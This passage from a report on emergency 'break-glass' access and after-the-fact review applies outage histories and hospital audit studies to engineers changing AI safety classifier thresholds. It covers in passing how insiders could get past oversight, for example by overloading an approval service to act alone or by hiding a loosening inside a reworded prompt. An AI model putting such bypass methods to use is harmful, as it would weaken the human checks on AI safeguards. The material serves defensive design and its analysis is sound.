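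Automatic reversion restores the previous configuration unless someone confirms the new one. Network engineers use it because a bad change can cut them off from the device they are changing. On equipment covered by Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*, an unconfirmed change lasts 10 minutes by default. The underlying internet standard, quoted in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013), requires the device to revert the change if no confirmation arrives in time. The engineer who made the change can also confirm it, so confirmation tests whether the change works but does not provide two-person control. An AI company could require someone else to confirm it. A bad change would then end at the deadline even if no reviewer responded to the alert.

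Automatic reversion also undoes good changes. In the NANOG mailing-list thread *Junos config commit question*, one network operator describes keeping an egg timer next to the keyboard because, without it, the operator forgets to confirm changes and loses them. At an AI company, the same lapse could let an attack resume. If a stricter threshold expires at 6 a.m. while people are still using the jailbreak, the filter returns to 0.80 without anyone deciding that it should. Because ending an emergency tightening loosens the filter, it makes sense to keep the tightening in place until two people agree to end it, and to let only emergency loosening expire automatically. Reminders would help keep a needlessly strict filter from lasting for weeks.

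Automatic systems can also undo a change that a person made for a good reason. In August 2016, engineers at the discussion site Reddit turned off the autoscaler, a program that adds and removes servers as traffic changes, while they moved the database it relied on. In a talk published by InfoQ, a Reddit engineer explains that Puppet, a tool that keeps servers in their intended configuration, turned the autoscaler back on during its half-hourly check. The autoscaler was still reading the old database, so it treated the servers that had already moved as dead and shut down about a third of the fleet. BYU's *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11* reports that the shutdown took 16 seconds and the outage lasted an hour and a half, followed by another hour and a half of slow service. Puppet reversed the engineers' change because they had made it in a way that the tool treated as an error, so an emergency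 override needs to be recorded where such tools will detect it and leave it in place.

Facebook's *More details on today's outage* describes a related failure in 2010. An automated system replaced invalid configuration values with fresh copies from a central store, and someone changed the central copy to a value the system treated as invalid. Every client tried to correct it at once, sending hundreds of thousands of queries a second to the databases, and treated each failed query as another invalid value to fix. Facebook had to take the site down to break the loop. An automatic reversion could fail in the same way if the setting it restored no longer worked, although nothing had expired in Facebook's case. Reddit addressed this kind of risk by building a new autoscaler that cannot act on many servers at once. A reversion system for AI settings could similarly restore the old value on a few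 servers first, and call an engineer if those servers had trouble.

### Must someone be able to act alone?

*The Data Enclave Advantage* (Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson, 2025) proposes requiring several people to approve every emergency elevation. In this design, a break-glass account has no permissions of its own and exists only to request them. Once the approvers agree, the system automatically grants the permission for a very short time and alerts the security team.

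In their white paper from the startup AlienGiraffe AI, Bistolfi and colleagues argue from past breaches and do not test the design. Their main evidence against traditional emergency accounts is a breach of Microsoft's corporate email. They say the attacker used an account with exactly this type of access, but they also describe it as an old test account that had accumulated privileges over the years. The breach is a good argument against standing access, but it is little evidence for how many people should approve a temporary grant. They do not discuss what happens when the approvers cannot be reached.

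Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends that organizations keep accounts that permanently hold the Global Administrator role, which gives unrestricted control, and use them only when normal access fails. Its examples include a mistake in the just-in-time system that prevents anyone from activating a role, and a setup in which every top administrator is only eligible for the role and activation requires approval, which could leave no one able to approve.

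CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, requires federal agencies to set up approval and an alert for any activation of the Global Administrator role. Agencies may not assign highly privileged roles permanently, except to emergency and service accounts. According to Tenable's *MS.AAD.7.6v1*, the approval requirement is meant to make it harder for an attacker with stolen credentials to take over. An emergency account with permanent privileges lacks that protection, so the organization has to guard its credentials unusually well.

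Google's rule for its own most critical services is close to what Bistolfi and colleagues want, but it requires only one approver. Even in an emergency, no one can get access without a colleague's approval, unless Google is locked out of its own systems. For that case, it keeps special keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records everything anyone does with them. Beekley and Bird's team has a similar last resort, which it uses only when a change is urgent, the tools cannot make it, and the approval service is unavailable. Yet Google's commercial tool lets customers give emergency responders access without any approval.

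Staffing may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each approver has a 90% chance of answering within five minutes. An operator that needs two approvals and has only two approvers will get both in time 81% of the time. With five approvers, it will get at least two more than 99.9% of the time. A company with engineers awake in several time zones can therefore require two approvals with little risk of delay, while a startup where three people understand the classifier is better off asking for one. The calculation assumes that approvers miss calls independently, which stops being true if the paging system fails.

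Having more approvers doesn't help when the approval service is down, so it is hard to avoid giving engineers some way to act alone. An AI company could limit this access to repairing the approval service and tightening safeguards. To loosen a safeguard, an engineer would first have to get the service working and then ask a colleague for approval.

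## Emergency access when the access system itself has failed

If an approval service runs on the same machines or network as the systems it protects, one failure can take down both. This is a circular dependency, in which the tool needed to repair a system depends on that system. Cloudflare, for example, secures its own operations with the products it sells, and it has published detailed accounts of two outages in which staff could not reach their tools.

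### Cloudflare's two outages

On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions put duplicate entries into a file used by Cloudflare's bot-detection classifier. According to Cloudflare (2025), the file normally held about 60 entries. The duplicates pushed it over the limit of 200, and the software that carries customers' traffic crashed when it tried to read the file.

Cloudflare Access, which checks people's identities before letting them into a company's internal applications, relied on that same software. Most people who tried to log in through Access could not get in until 13:05 UTC, more than an hour and a half after the first errors, though anyone already logged in could keep working. Cloudflare's customers also had trouble logging in to change their settings, because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's tool for telling people from bots, which was down too.

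Engineers reduced the login failures by moving Access to an older version of the traffic software, and had a good copy of the file in place everywhere by 14:30. Cloudflare's later plan puts the outage at about two hours and ten minutes, although the times in its first account, 11:20 to 14:30, are more than three hours apart. Login trouble then returned for 50 minutes because customers trying to get back in overloaded the dashboard. An emergency login service sized for five people could fail in the same way if two hundred tried to use it at once.

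The December 5 outage, which hit 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes, began with the urgent protective change for React. Cloudflare was increasing the amount of each web request that its firewall could inspect from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. According to Cloudflare (2025), this change went out gradually and did not itself break the network. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so engineers switched it off using a system that sends changes to every server within seconds. They followed the standard procedure for Cloudflare's kill switch, but nobody had ever used the switch on this kind of rule, and doing so triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years.

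Cloudflare later defended the strict access controls that had slowed its staff in both outages, but promised to remove circular dependencies or make them quick to bypass. It did not say how long the lockouts had delayed the repairs. In December, 21 minutes passed between the automated alerts and the repair, and better emergency access could have eliminated only part of that time.

### Other ways to lose access

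In OpenAI's outage of December 2024, engineers could not use the control system because it was overloaded, not because they lacked permission. They tried to reduce the load by shrinking the groups of servers, blocking other requests and adding capacity, and recovered the first group 80 minutes after finding the cause. OpenAI then promised break-glass mechanisms that would let engineers reach the control system in any circumstances. The company would need to reserve some of the system's capacity for emergencies or build another way in, since a spare password would not help engineers reach an overloaded system.

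Facebook's outage in October 2021 disabled both its main network and the backup network that gave engineers another way in. Facebook (2021) explains that a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected its data centers worldwide, after a bug prevented an auditing tool from blocking it. Many internal tools also stopped working. Engineers had to travel to the data centers to work on the equipment, which took longer because Facebook had deliberately made the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to alter. The company considered better security on ordinary days worth the slower recovery.

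An AI company could accept a similar delay if its classifiers fail closed, since the main harm would be downtime. If they fail open, the service gives unfiltered answers throughout the travel time, so the company needs a faster way in or a separate means of stopping the service.

### How Cloudflare widened access

In a post dated May 1, 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished its repair programme. Before the repairs, only a handful of people could use break-glass access, and it gave them a limited set of tools. During the programme, staff listed the tools they needed for monitoring, debugging and changing live systems. They then built backup authorization for 18 key services, supported by emergency scripts and proxies, and made access more widely available. After exercises in small teams, more than 200 people took part in an engineering-wide drill on April 7.

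Cloudflare does not say how many people now have emergency access, whether they need approval to use it, whether the logs would survive an outage, or who reviews what people do with the access. It mentions a company-wide changelog, but not whether emergency changes appear in it. It also gives no results from the drill, such as how many participants got in or how long they took. Cloudflare may have good answers, but other companies cannot copy its safeguards from what it has published.

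Little public evidence has emerged since then of how well the new arrangements work. APIStatus.watch's *Cloudflare outage on Nov 26, 2026* (2026) reproduces the official updates on a failure of the dashboard and the interface that customers' software uses to change settings. Cloudflare had a fix in place after 36 minutes and closed the incident after 2 hours and 13 minutes. The updates do not mention emergency access, so they do not show whether it helped.

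### Google's stricter advice

Barrett and colleagues recommend more restrictions than Cloudflare describes. In general, they would give break-glass access only to site reliability engineers, the staff responsible for keeping a service running. They also recommend that operators monitor every use closely and that the responsible teams test the access regularly.

Barrett and colleagues' most unusual recommendation is to rely on physical location when the normal access checks fail. Google usually checks the person and the device, and gives no extra trust to people connecting from inside its offices. If those checks stop working, engineers can get in only from "panic rooms", which have additional physical access controls. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge the irony of falling back on location, which the normal system doesn't trust.

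Google has used these rooms in a real emergency. Google's *Emergency Response* describes an engineer sending a change to the company's anti-abuse configuration to the whole world at once. Nearly all of Google's public-facing systems began crashing repeatedly, and many internal tools failed too. Some on-call engineers thought the office network was down and went to the panic rooms. The engineer who had made the change happened to see complaints in the company's chat channels and reversed it within five minutes. Google says its backup tools worked well, but that engineers needed to know them better and test them more routinely.

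Panic rooms suit a company with staffed offices in several time zones. If a startup's only on-call engineer is at home at 2 a.m., traveling to the room could take longer than the outage. A hardened device kept at home would be faster, though a thief could reach it more easily than a guarded room.

Restricting access to reliability engineers may still leave many people with it. In *Zero Touch Prod*, a conference talk about Google's production systems, Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) assume 14 engineers per on-call team, so 100 services would need 1,400. They calculate that if each engineer has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage, the chance of at least one such outage is under 1.4% for a single team but over 75% for all 1,400 engineers. The error rate is assumed, but the calculation shows how much the risk can grow as more people get access. Limiting each team to its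 own service would not reduce the 75%, but it would limit what each mistake or stolen account could damage. Cloudflare does not say whether someone with emergency access can reach all 18 services or only their own.

The credentials also have to work during the outage. In its advice on recovery, Google warns against emergency credentials that depend on single sign-on, the central service through which staff normally log in. It adds that short-lived credentials become a "time bomb" if they expire before the outage ends. An engineer with a one-hour grant could lose access partway through a four-hour repair, with no working service to renew it. Google therefore accepts the additional risk of credentials that last longer than any outage it expects.

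### Why people need to practise

People forget how to use tools they rarely need, and Google warns that human confusion can make break-glass tools useless even when the technology works. It recommends setting a minimum period between required exercises. A team leader can excuse someone who regularly does equivalent work.

When a system has long been reliable, staff can be especially unprepared for its failure. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2012 failure of an internal Google password manager that had run for five years without an outage. Google had told thousands of employees that the Wi-Fi password on its buses had changed, and their rush to look it up overwhelmed the system. The on-call engineer had never dealt with a failure of the service, and the recovery eventually required a power drill.

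Drills can cause outages. Google once blocked access to one test database out of a hundred to find out which systems depended on it. Within minutes, staff and outside users lost access to key services. Engineers tried to reverse the permission change but failed because nobody had tested the rollback procedure. They restored access within an hour by another method. An AI company could start with a harmless setting on a few servers and test restoring it before trying a larger drill.

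Drills also miss failures that nobody thought to include. Facebook had regularly practised losing a whole data center or region, which helped it restart after its 2021 outage without overloading its electrical systems. But it had never practised losing the network that connected its data centers. For an AI company, the equivalent exercise would be to make the approval service, the normal login and the central log unavailable together, then see whether an engineer can tighten a filter and whether a reviewer can find out about the change.

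### When the approval service or the proxy is down

Google's safe proxies rely on a separate approval service to find a colleague who can approve a command. Czapiński and Wolafka list what engineers can do when different parts of this system fail.

If the approval service is down, engineers can call the team that runs it, or ask to act alone and give a reason. Czapiński and Wolafka think a request to act alone should probably alert security staff to review it. The only protection missing is a second person's approval, because the proxy still works and can restrict what the engineer does and log each command.

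If the proxy is running but a system it depends on has failed, engineers can call the team responsible for that system or use the system's own break-glass access. They can also ask the proxy's team to put the proxy into an emergency mode in which, for example, it stores its audit logs locally. Central reviewers may then not see the logs until later.

If the proxy is down, engineers request temporary membership of the groups with direct access to production. This restores the arrangement that the proxies replaced, so the proxies no longer limit what people can do or how fast they can do it. It may also leave a much poorer record. Czapiński and Wolafka do not say what happens if the system that manages the groups is also down. An operator would then need something like the offline keys that Google keeps for its most critical services.

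Engineers should therefore use the option that bypasses the least. However, someone could deliberately cause a failure in order to bypass more. Google describes a similar weakness in systems that check whether a credential is still valid. If such a system accepts old credentials whenever it cannot reach a service it relies on, an attacker can flood that service and log in with credentials the company has already revoked. An insider could likewise overload an approval service to get permission to act alone. One defence is to require someone outside the engineer's team to confirm the outage before emergency access opens.

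### Keeping a record when the central log is down

Emergency access that does not depend on the normal systems also bypasses their logs. Requiring it to write to the central log means a logging failure can block the repair, but if it works without any log, an insider can wait for an outage and make changes that nobody can trace. Storing the log locally and uploading it later avoids both problems, but the local copy needs protection from the person whose actions it records.

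Suppose an AI company keeps its approvals, feature flags, classifier thresholds and logs on one platform, and the platform goes down at 2 a.m. during a jailbreak attack. The classifiers keep running on their last settings. The on-call engineer wants to lower a threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 but cannot ask for approval, change the setting or record the change. Emergency access to the platform would not help because the platform itself is down, so the company needs a small tool that reaches the classifier servers directly.

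Barrett and colleagues describe a suitable design for updating web servers. A short script receives a configuration file, checks that it makes sense and restarts the server, and the key that runs the script can do nothing else. Logging the file, or a fingerprint computed from its contents, records the whole action. They warn that this design is hard to extend to many tasks, but an emergency tool has to perform only a few.

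With local logging, the change could go like this:

1. The tool writes an entry on the server with the engineer's name, the time, the reason, and the old and new thresholds. If it cannot write the entry, it refuses to make the change.
2. It sends a copy to a machine outside the platform that the engineer cannot administer, and sends the security team a text message.
3. It changes the threshold and logs whether the change worked.
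4. When the platform recovers, the tool uploads the entries with their original times and marks them for review.
5. The platform compares the live settings on every server with the approved settings and the uploaded entries. A reviewer investigates any difference that the entries do not explain.

The outside copy in step 2 matters because someone with full control of a server can delete a log that exists only there. The comparison in step 5 finds unexplained changes that are still in effect, but would miss a filter that someone switched off for an hour and then restored.

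Google makes a similar comparison for the files on its machines. Each machine keeps fingerprints of its files, and a central service checks them against the intended versions, which makes it harder for an attacker to hide a change. The system also repairs the differences it finds. At the AI company, automatic repair could reset the threshold to 0.80 during the attack, much as Puppet undid the Reddit engineers' change. Automatic repair should therefore not run until the emergency entries have arrived.

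Late uploads also delay review. In the earlier invented example, a review within 20 minutes kept the expected harm from loosening a safeguard without approval under 2 units. If those 20 minutes start four hours late because the log is unavailable, the expected harm rises to about 22 units, slightly more than the 20 units from waiting for approval. The text message in step 2 lets someone begin the review before the upload.

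The company may be able to keep two-person control during an outage. The approval service normally finds a colleague and records the answer, but the engineer can also find one by phone. The colleague could then sign the exact change with a personal security key, and the classifier server could check both people's signatures against a list it stores locally. If that list is out of date, it might still include someone who left the company yesterday. To reduce this risk, the company could follow Google's advice for revoked credentials and have each server keep its own copy of the revocation list, using the latest version until a new one arrives. Engineers would then need to act alone during an outage only if they could not reach a colleague by phone.

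## What after-the-fact review can detect and deter

When an engineer has changed a setting alone, the second person can no longer approve the change and has to judge it from the record. The reviewer needs to answer four questions:

1. Was there an emergency?
2. Did the action fit the emergency?
3. Did the engineer change anything else?
4. Is the approved setting back in place, or have two people agreed to keep the new one?

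Suppose an engineer lowers the jailbreak classifier's threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 at 2 a.m. An incident record from 1:40 a.m. showing that harmful exchanges with scores around 0.75 were getting through would establish that there was an emergency. It would also help show that the change was a suitable response, because a threshold of 0.70 would catch those exchanges. Confirming that the engineer did nothing else is the hardest part, since the reviewer has to show that something did not happen. An insider could fix the threshold and exempt a friend's account in the same few minutes, and the genuine emergency would explain why the insider was in the system. The reviewer also has to check that the emergency change was reversed, which is easy to forget once the attack is over.

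### What the log has to record

Barrett and colleagues find log entries most useful when they record specific actions, such as pushing a file with a particular cryptographic hash, or fingerprint. A reviewer can find the stored version with that fingerprint, compare it with the previous version, and see every line that changed. A reviewer can't answer most of the four questions from an entry that records only an emergency session.

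| Question | "Pushed config with this hash" | "Opened a session" |
|---|---|---|
| Was there an emergency? | Only if the entry links to an incident | Only if the entry links to an incident |
| Did the action fit? | Yes, by comparing the two versions | No |
| Did anything else change? | Yes, if the tool can only push that file | No |
| Is the approved setting back? | Yes, by comparing hashes with the live file | Only by checking everything the session could reach |

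The hash is useful only if the company kept the file it came from. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many programs that record everything an engineer types, so such recording may not be enough to fix the second kind of entry. Even a complete transcript can be hard to review. Some programs redraw the whole screen, so the reviewer has to replay their output, and one connection can carry several sessions at once.

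Logs can be poor for years without anyone noticing. In *Analysis of the quality of hospital information systems audit trails*, Cruz-Correia, Boldt and colleagues (2013) contacted eight Portuguese hospitals and obtained seven logs from four of them. Only three of the logs were understandable, and only three were complete. The hospitals averaged 21 information systems each, but the heads of IT interviewed could name only about one per hospital that kept an audit trail. They said people rarely or never asked for the data. In one hospital, staff had turned off logging in a laboratory system. Only one of the seven logs was detailed enough to test for consistency, and 1.6% of the actions in it came after the user had supposedly logged out.

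This was a small sample of willing hospitals more than a decade ago, and the logs covered ordinary access to records, so the percentages are weak evidence about AI companies. But the same neglect could plausibly happen elsewhere. An operator could guard against it by asking a reviewer to answer the four questions from a practice entry before the first real emergency.

### Reasons that software can check

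Structured justification helps most with the first question. When Google's support staff look at a customer's payment details, they can attach the customer's case number, and software can then confirm that the details belong to the customer who opened the case. Barrett and colleagues say these references let Google review far more events than it otherwise could. For a threshold change, software could also check that someone opened the incident before the engineer made the change. An engineer who opens an incident afterwards may have been busy or may be inventing an excuse.

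Software can sometimes find the reason for an access when nobody entered one. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) studied more than 4.5 million accesses to patient records at the University of Michigan Health System. The software searched the hospital's other data for a link between the employee and the patient, such as an appointment with that doctor or with a colleague in the same department. It found an explanation for over 94% of accesses. But the hospital logged more than 4 million accesses in one week, so an unexplained 6% could still leave about 240,000 for people to examine.

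An explanation can also be wrong. One of Fabbri and LeFevre's example explanations for an access is that the same employee had opened the record before. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports 326 repeat violations by staff at another hospital who had received no warning, 313 of them involving the same patient as the first violation. That rule would have excused all 313 violations. At an AI company, a link to an open incident and the on-call rota would explain why an engineer was using emergency access, but would not show that the engineer made the right change.

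Dekker, den Hartog and Etalle, in *Audit-based Compliance Control (AC2) for EHR Systems*, propose making people prove afterwards that they had permission. The system confirms who users are but lets them act before it checks most of their permissions. Users keep evidence in a secure log, and an auditor can later ask for a formal proof that the hospital's rules allowed any given action, which software then checks. In one of their scenarios, a patient arrives ill while her usual doctor is off duty, and another doctor treats her immediately. Half an hour later the patient records her consent, which becomes part of the second doctor's proof.

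An AI company could write a similar rule allowing an on-call engineer to lower a classifier's threshold, within a tested range, while an incident about that classifier is open. The engineer's proof would be the rota, the incident record and the log entry for the change. This would work much less well for a rewritten system prompt, because no simple rule can define which wordings are acceptable. Dekker and colleagues demonstrate the idea on an invented case and do not report a hospital trial. They acknowledge that the approach "does not prevent misbehavior", and so lacks the guarantees that military systems need.

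### Who should review

Barrett and colleagues want a reviewer who understands what the action does and can judge it objectively. A teammate usually has the knowledge. Someone who works on the classifier would know that 0.70 was a sensible response to the attack, and might notice a colleague repeatedly using emergency access to reach something the job doesn't require. But a teammate may also be a friend, or may expect the same leniency when their own access is reviewed. An outside auditor has no such friendship but may want the company to hire them again.

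At Google, teams generally review their own break-glass use, and a reliability team might go through the past week's cases at its regular meeting. This puts some social pressure on engineers to use the normal tools, and to improve those tools if they are inadequate. A central group looks for intruders, because an intruder who moves from one team's systems to another's may leave only a couple of odd events in each, and neither team would see the pattern. The central group can also set tripwires, which are extra log events that few employees know about.

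An AI company needs both kinds of review for the same reason. The classifier team can judge the new threshold but may not know that the same account also changed another team's feature flag. In a small company, everyone who understands the classifier may have worked on the incident. A security engineer from another team could then lead the review and ask them to explain the change, so that nobody signs off on their own work.

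Reviewers can become careless or feel unable to criticise a senior colleague. Barrett and colleagues suggest having someone independent audit all approvals of a certain type, or a percentage of them. A company could check its after-the-fact reviews the same way, by giving a second reviewer a few cases each month without the first reviewer's verdict.

### When the prospect of review deters misuse

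Review can discourage misuse as well as find it. Suppose that misusing emergency access is worth *g* to an insider, that the company detects misuse with probability *p*, and that the penalty costs the insider *L*. On average the insider gains *g* and loses *p* × *L*, so misuse does not pay when

*pL* > *g*

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) applies the same calculation to people who make false claims to get benefits or credit. One of its real examples is China's fines for unlicensed exports, which are five to ten times the illicit turnover. If the exporter's gain equals the turnover, a tenfold fine deters when the chance of detection is above 10%, and a fivefold fine deters when it is above 20%.

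The number of emergencies matters because reviewers have limited time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team can review 6 events a month and recognises misuse 80% of the time. If engineers use break-glass access 6 times a month, the team reviews every use, so *p*, the chance of catching misuse, is 0.8 and the penalty has to be more than 1.25 times the gain. If they use it 600 times a month, the team reviews one use in a hundred, so *p* falls to 0.008 and the penalty has to be more than 125 times the gain. Few companies could increase their penalties that much, since the worst most can do on their own is dismiss someone. A high volume can also make review impossible, as it did at a Norwegian hospital where nobody could audit the log of emergency accesses.

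Severe penalties also have drawbacks, which *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) includes in a mathematical model of an auditor and an employee. The auditor can inspect only one of several possible violations, and chooses how likely each inspection is and how severe the punishment will be. The employee knows these choices and picks the violation with the best expected return. Harsher punishment deters more, but it reduces the auditor's payoff even when nobody is caught, because a fearful workplace is less productive. The main result is an efficient method for getting as close as desired to the auditor's best strategy. The paper does not test it on real employees, but the assumption that the employee knows the policy is sensible for engineers, who usually know how their company reviews changes.

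Their model also shows why a team should not choose all its reviews at random. Suppose that 10 of the 600 emergency changes loosened a safeguard. If the team uses all 6 reviews on those 10, *p* for a loosening change rises from 0.008 to 0.48. But the other 590 changes then go unreviewed, so an insider would try to do the same damage with a change the system doesn't count as loosening, such as a subtly reworded prompt. The team should keep at least one or two reviews for those other changes. Das and colleagues' method similarly audits the most valuable claims most often, so that no false claim is noticeably more rewarding than the others.

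Hiring more reviewers helps only with the changes they can judge. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to auditors who can each examine only some violations, such as managers who check only their own staff. A company might have plenty of security staff who can review a user exemption but only two who can review a classifier threshold. The chance of detecting an improper threshold change would then depend on how much time those two have.

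### What hospitals show about deterrence

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *To Warn or Not to Warn*, tested an audit game on access logs from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. On an average working day in 2017, staff opened records about 192,000 times and set off about 460 alerts, for instance by opening the record of a neighbour or of someone with the same last name. The vast majority of alerts were false alarms. They assumed that auditors could check 30, 50 or 70 alerts a day, and based the employee's gains and losses on an expert's advice. Given those gains and losses, an audit chance of about 12% to 19%, depending on the type of alert, would deter a rational employee. Fifty checks spread evenly over 460 alerts give a chance of about 11%, which is too low for every type.

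Their solution is to warn some users that the access may be investigated, and to concentrate the checks on those users. If a 16% chance of an audit deters an attacker, 50 checks are enough to back up warnings on about 310 alerts. However, an attacker who sees no warning may be able to infer that an audit is unlikely. In simulations with the lowest costs they tried, warnings improved the auditor's results by 16% with 30 checks a day and by 77% with 70.

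Warnings also put off honest users. When Vanderbilt's existing system displayed a warning, 18.6% of users abandoned their requests. Some may have been snooping, but Yan and colleagues count these abandoned requests as a loss because so few alerts come from real attacks. If an engineer gives up during a jailbreak attack, the filter stays unchanged. A warning on the emergency tool should therefore say that its use will be reviewed, without suggesting that using it is suspicious.

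Yan and colleagues also considered an attacker who waits until the auditors have used up the day's checks. A team that reviewed the first 6 emergency changes of each month would have the same problem, because an insider could wait for the seventh. Choosing 6 at random after the month ends would prevent this, but some changes would wait weeks for review.

Jiang and colleagues report that over seven months in 2018, a large academic hospital identified 444 employees who had opened patients' records without permission. It emailed 219 of them on the night of the violation and sent nothing to the other 225. Of those who got an email, 4 did it again (2%), compared with 90 of the others (40%). The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the email probably worked by convincing people that someone was watching and that a penalty could follow.

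The difference is striking, but the trial has weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues call it nonrandomized but also say that the hospital selected the recipients at random, which makes it hard to know how comparable the groups were. One of the three authors worked for Protenus, a monitoring company. The trial also compared a prompt warning with no warning, so it cannot show how much of the benefit would remain if the warning came a week later. Some repeat offences did happen quickly. Among the employees who got no email, 88 of the 326 repeat violations came within ten days of the first, too soon for a monthly review to prevent most of them.

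### Where act-first access makes sense

Zhao and Johnson (2010), in *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives*, argue for letting employees raise their own access and auditing them later. Strict limits on access often fail, and 50% to 90% of employees at one large investment bank had more access than they needed. In their mathematical model, a firm that combines audits with suitable incentives can give people the access they need without giving them too much. Schneier on Security's *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?* (2009) describes Johnson's plans for rewards as well as penalties, and mentions that Intel issues "speeding tickets" to violators. Small, frequent penalties like these are easier to apply than dismissal and less likely to discourage legitimate use.

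Tuck School of Business' *A Longer Leash* reports that Zhao and Johnson advise against letting people act first and reviewing their actions afterward when a firm's most sensitive information is involved. Presumably, one undetected abuse could do more harm than all the time saved is worth. The same reasoning would let an engineer change a feature flag for a new menu without prior approval, but not weaken a filter for weapons instructions by changing its threshold.

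### The false-alarm problem

When there are too many emergency uses to read, a company may use software to flag suspicious ones. Most flags will be wrong if misuse is rare. Suppose that 1 use in 1,000 is misuse, and that the software flags 80% of misuse and 2% of legitimate use. Out of 100,000 uses, it would flag 80 of the 100 cases of misuse and 1,998 of the 99,900 legitimate uses. A reviewer would therefore investigate about 25 legitimate uses for every case of misuse. After clearing twenty engineers in a row, the reviewer may check the next one less carefully. Barrett and colleagues warn that audits can become rubber stamps unless the company's culture supports careful review.

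Even so, reviewing flagged cases would be far better than picking cases at random. With 600 uses a month, the software would flag about 12, and the team from the earlier example could review 6 of them. The software catches 80% of misuse, and the team reviews about 48% of the flags and recognises 80% of the misuse it reviews. Multiplying these gives a *p* of about 0.31, compared with 0.008 for random selection. The penalty would then need to be a little over 3 times the gain instead of 125 times. This advantage would shrink if insiders learned what the software looks for, which is a good reason to keep some random reviews.

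A second check could reduce the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 62% of the events that both checks flagged would be actual misuse. But requiring both to flag an event would increase the share of misuse missed from 20% to 36%. In practice, the checks would often make the same mistakes, because both would probably rely on the same logs.

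### How soon the review has to happen

Review cannot undo earlier harm, so the review deadline should depend on how fast a bad change does harm. Suppose an engineer switches off a classifier during an outage and forgets to turn it back on, and attackers then do 100 units of harm an hour. If this happens just after a weekly review meeting, the classifier stays off until the next meeting 168 hours later, and the harm reaches 16,800 units. If someone reviews the change and restores the classifier within an hour, the harm is at most 100 units.

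A company can set a review deadline for each change by dividing the most harm it will accept from one bad change by the estimated harm per hour. If it accepts 50 units, it has to review the disabled classifier within 30 minutes. A slightly overcautious filter that does a quarter of a unit an hour could wait 200 hours, so the weekly meeting would be soon enough. The estimates will be rough, but they can still separate changes that need a phone call from those that can wait for a meeting.

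The rule assumes that harm builds up steadily. If an attacker is waiting for a weapons filter to go down, nearly all the damage may happen in the first ten minutes, and even a review after 30 minutes would be too late. Such a change needs a second person's approval beforehand, or another safeguard that stays on while the first is off.

Fast review also requires someone to be available. Six emergencies a month would mean a phone call about every five days, while 600 would mean about 20 a day and probably a dedicated rota. If a reviewer always answers within half an hour, the engineer could have asked that person for approval first. Acting without approval therefore saves half an hour at most, though that can still matter during an attack.

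In a quick review within the hour, a colleague can check what changed and whether the live setting is safe, and restore the approved setting if it isn't. A later meeting, with more people and more evidence, can decide whether the emergency justified acting alone and whether the team needs a better tool. The colleague should record the quick review separately from the later one, because someone who sees "reviewed" in the log might assume that both have happened.

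### Stolen accounts and honest mistakes

The condition *pL* > *g* applies to someone who expects to still be around to face the penalty. Dekker and colleagues note that a system of later justification needs a way to stop people from disappearing after an illegal action, and suggest an employment contract or a deposit. A contract will not deter an engineer who is leaving before the review. It also may not deter someone who has been offered a large sum by a foreign government, because *g* is then greater than any penalty the company can impose.

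Review deters a thief with a stolen account even less, because the log names the employee whose account it was. The thief has no job to lose, though they might lose access that took months to obtain. Review can still find the intrusion and shorten it. The reviewer should ask the employee by phone or in person whether they made the change, because a thief who controls the account could confirm it over chat.

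Harsher penalties would not prevent honest mistakes. An engineer who types 0.07 instead of 0.70 gains nothing by it and has not weighed the risk of getting caught. A harsher penalty could even lead the next engineer to hide a mistake, or to wait for approval while an attack continues. A reviewer who finds 0.07 in the log should restore the approved setting, check whether the attack is continuing, and then find out why the tool accepted the number.

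## How often emergency routes become routine: evidence from hospitals and software

A small team can properly review six emergency changes a month, but not 600. The value of after-the-fact review therefore depends heavily on how often people use the emergency route. Some hospitals have counted these uses in detail, and several found that staff were using the route for ordinary work.

The emergency share is the proportion of all changes or accesses that went through the emergency route. At 1%, the route is probably still an exception, but at 50%, the approval it bypasses no longer controls very much. The same log can produce very different figures depending on whether an operator divides emergency uses by all changes or counts the people who used the route, the records they opened with it, or the incidents that required it.

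### One log, several percentages

Portuguese law allows only staff who specialize in genetics to see genetic reports, so the ethics commission and board of São João hospital in Porto drew up a list of authorized people. Since May 2009, the hospital's system has warned anyone else who tries to open a report and required them to give a reason to continue. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) compared the 18 months before the warning was introduced with the 44 months after.

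In the later period, authorized staff opened reports 567 times. Unauthorized staff tried 5,608 times, breaking the glass in 3,071 cases and giving up at the warning in the other 2,537. They therefore made 91% of all attempts, and break-glass access accounted for 50% of attempts and 84% of completed views. The 84% is the best measure of the emergency share because it excludes attempts abandoned at the warning.

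Before the warning existed, unauthorized staff accounted for 842 of 1,001 views, also 84%. The warning created a record of reasons, but it doesn't seem to have changed who read the reports.

Ferreira and colleagues are more positive, and count the abandoned attempts as unauthorized accesses that the warning prevented. Calculations from their figures cast doubt on this. Unauthorized views per report per month fell by about 45% as the number of reports on file rose from 2,875 to 7,774, but views by authorized staff, who never saw a warning, fell by about 46% on the same measure. Some people may also have closed the warning and then tried again. One of the three heaviest users gave up 128 times and went ahead 131 times, always with the same reason, and Ferreira and colleagues also suspect repeated attempts. If people did try again, the log counts one visit to a report as both a prevented access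 and a completed one.

### Exceptions in Norwegian hospitals

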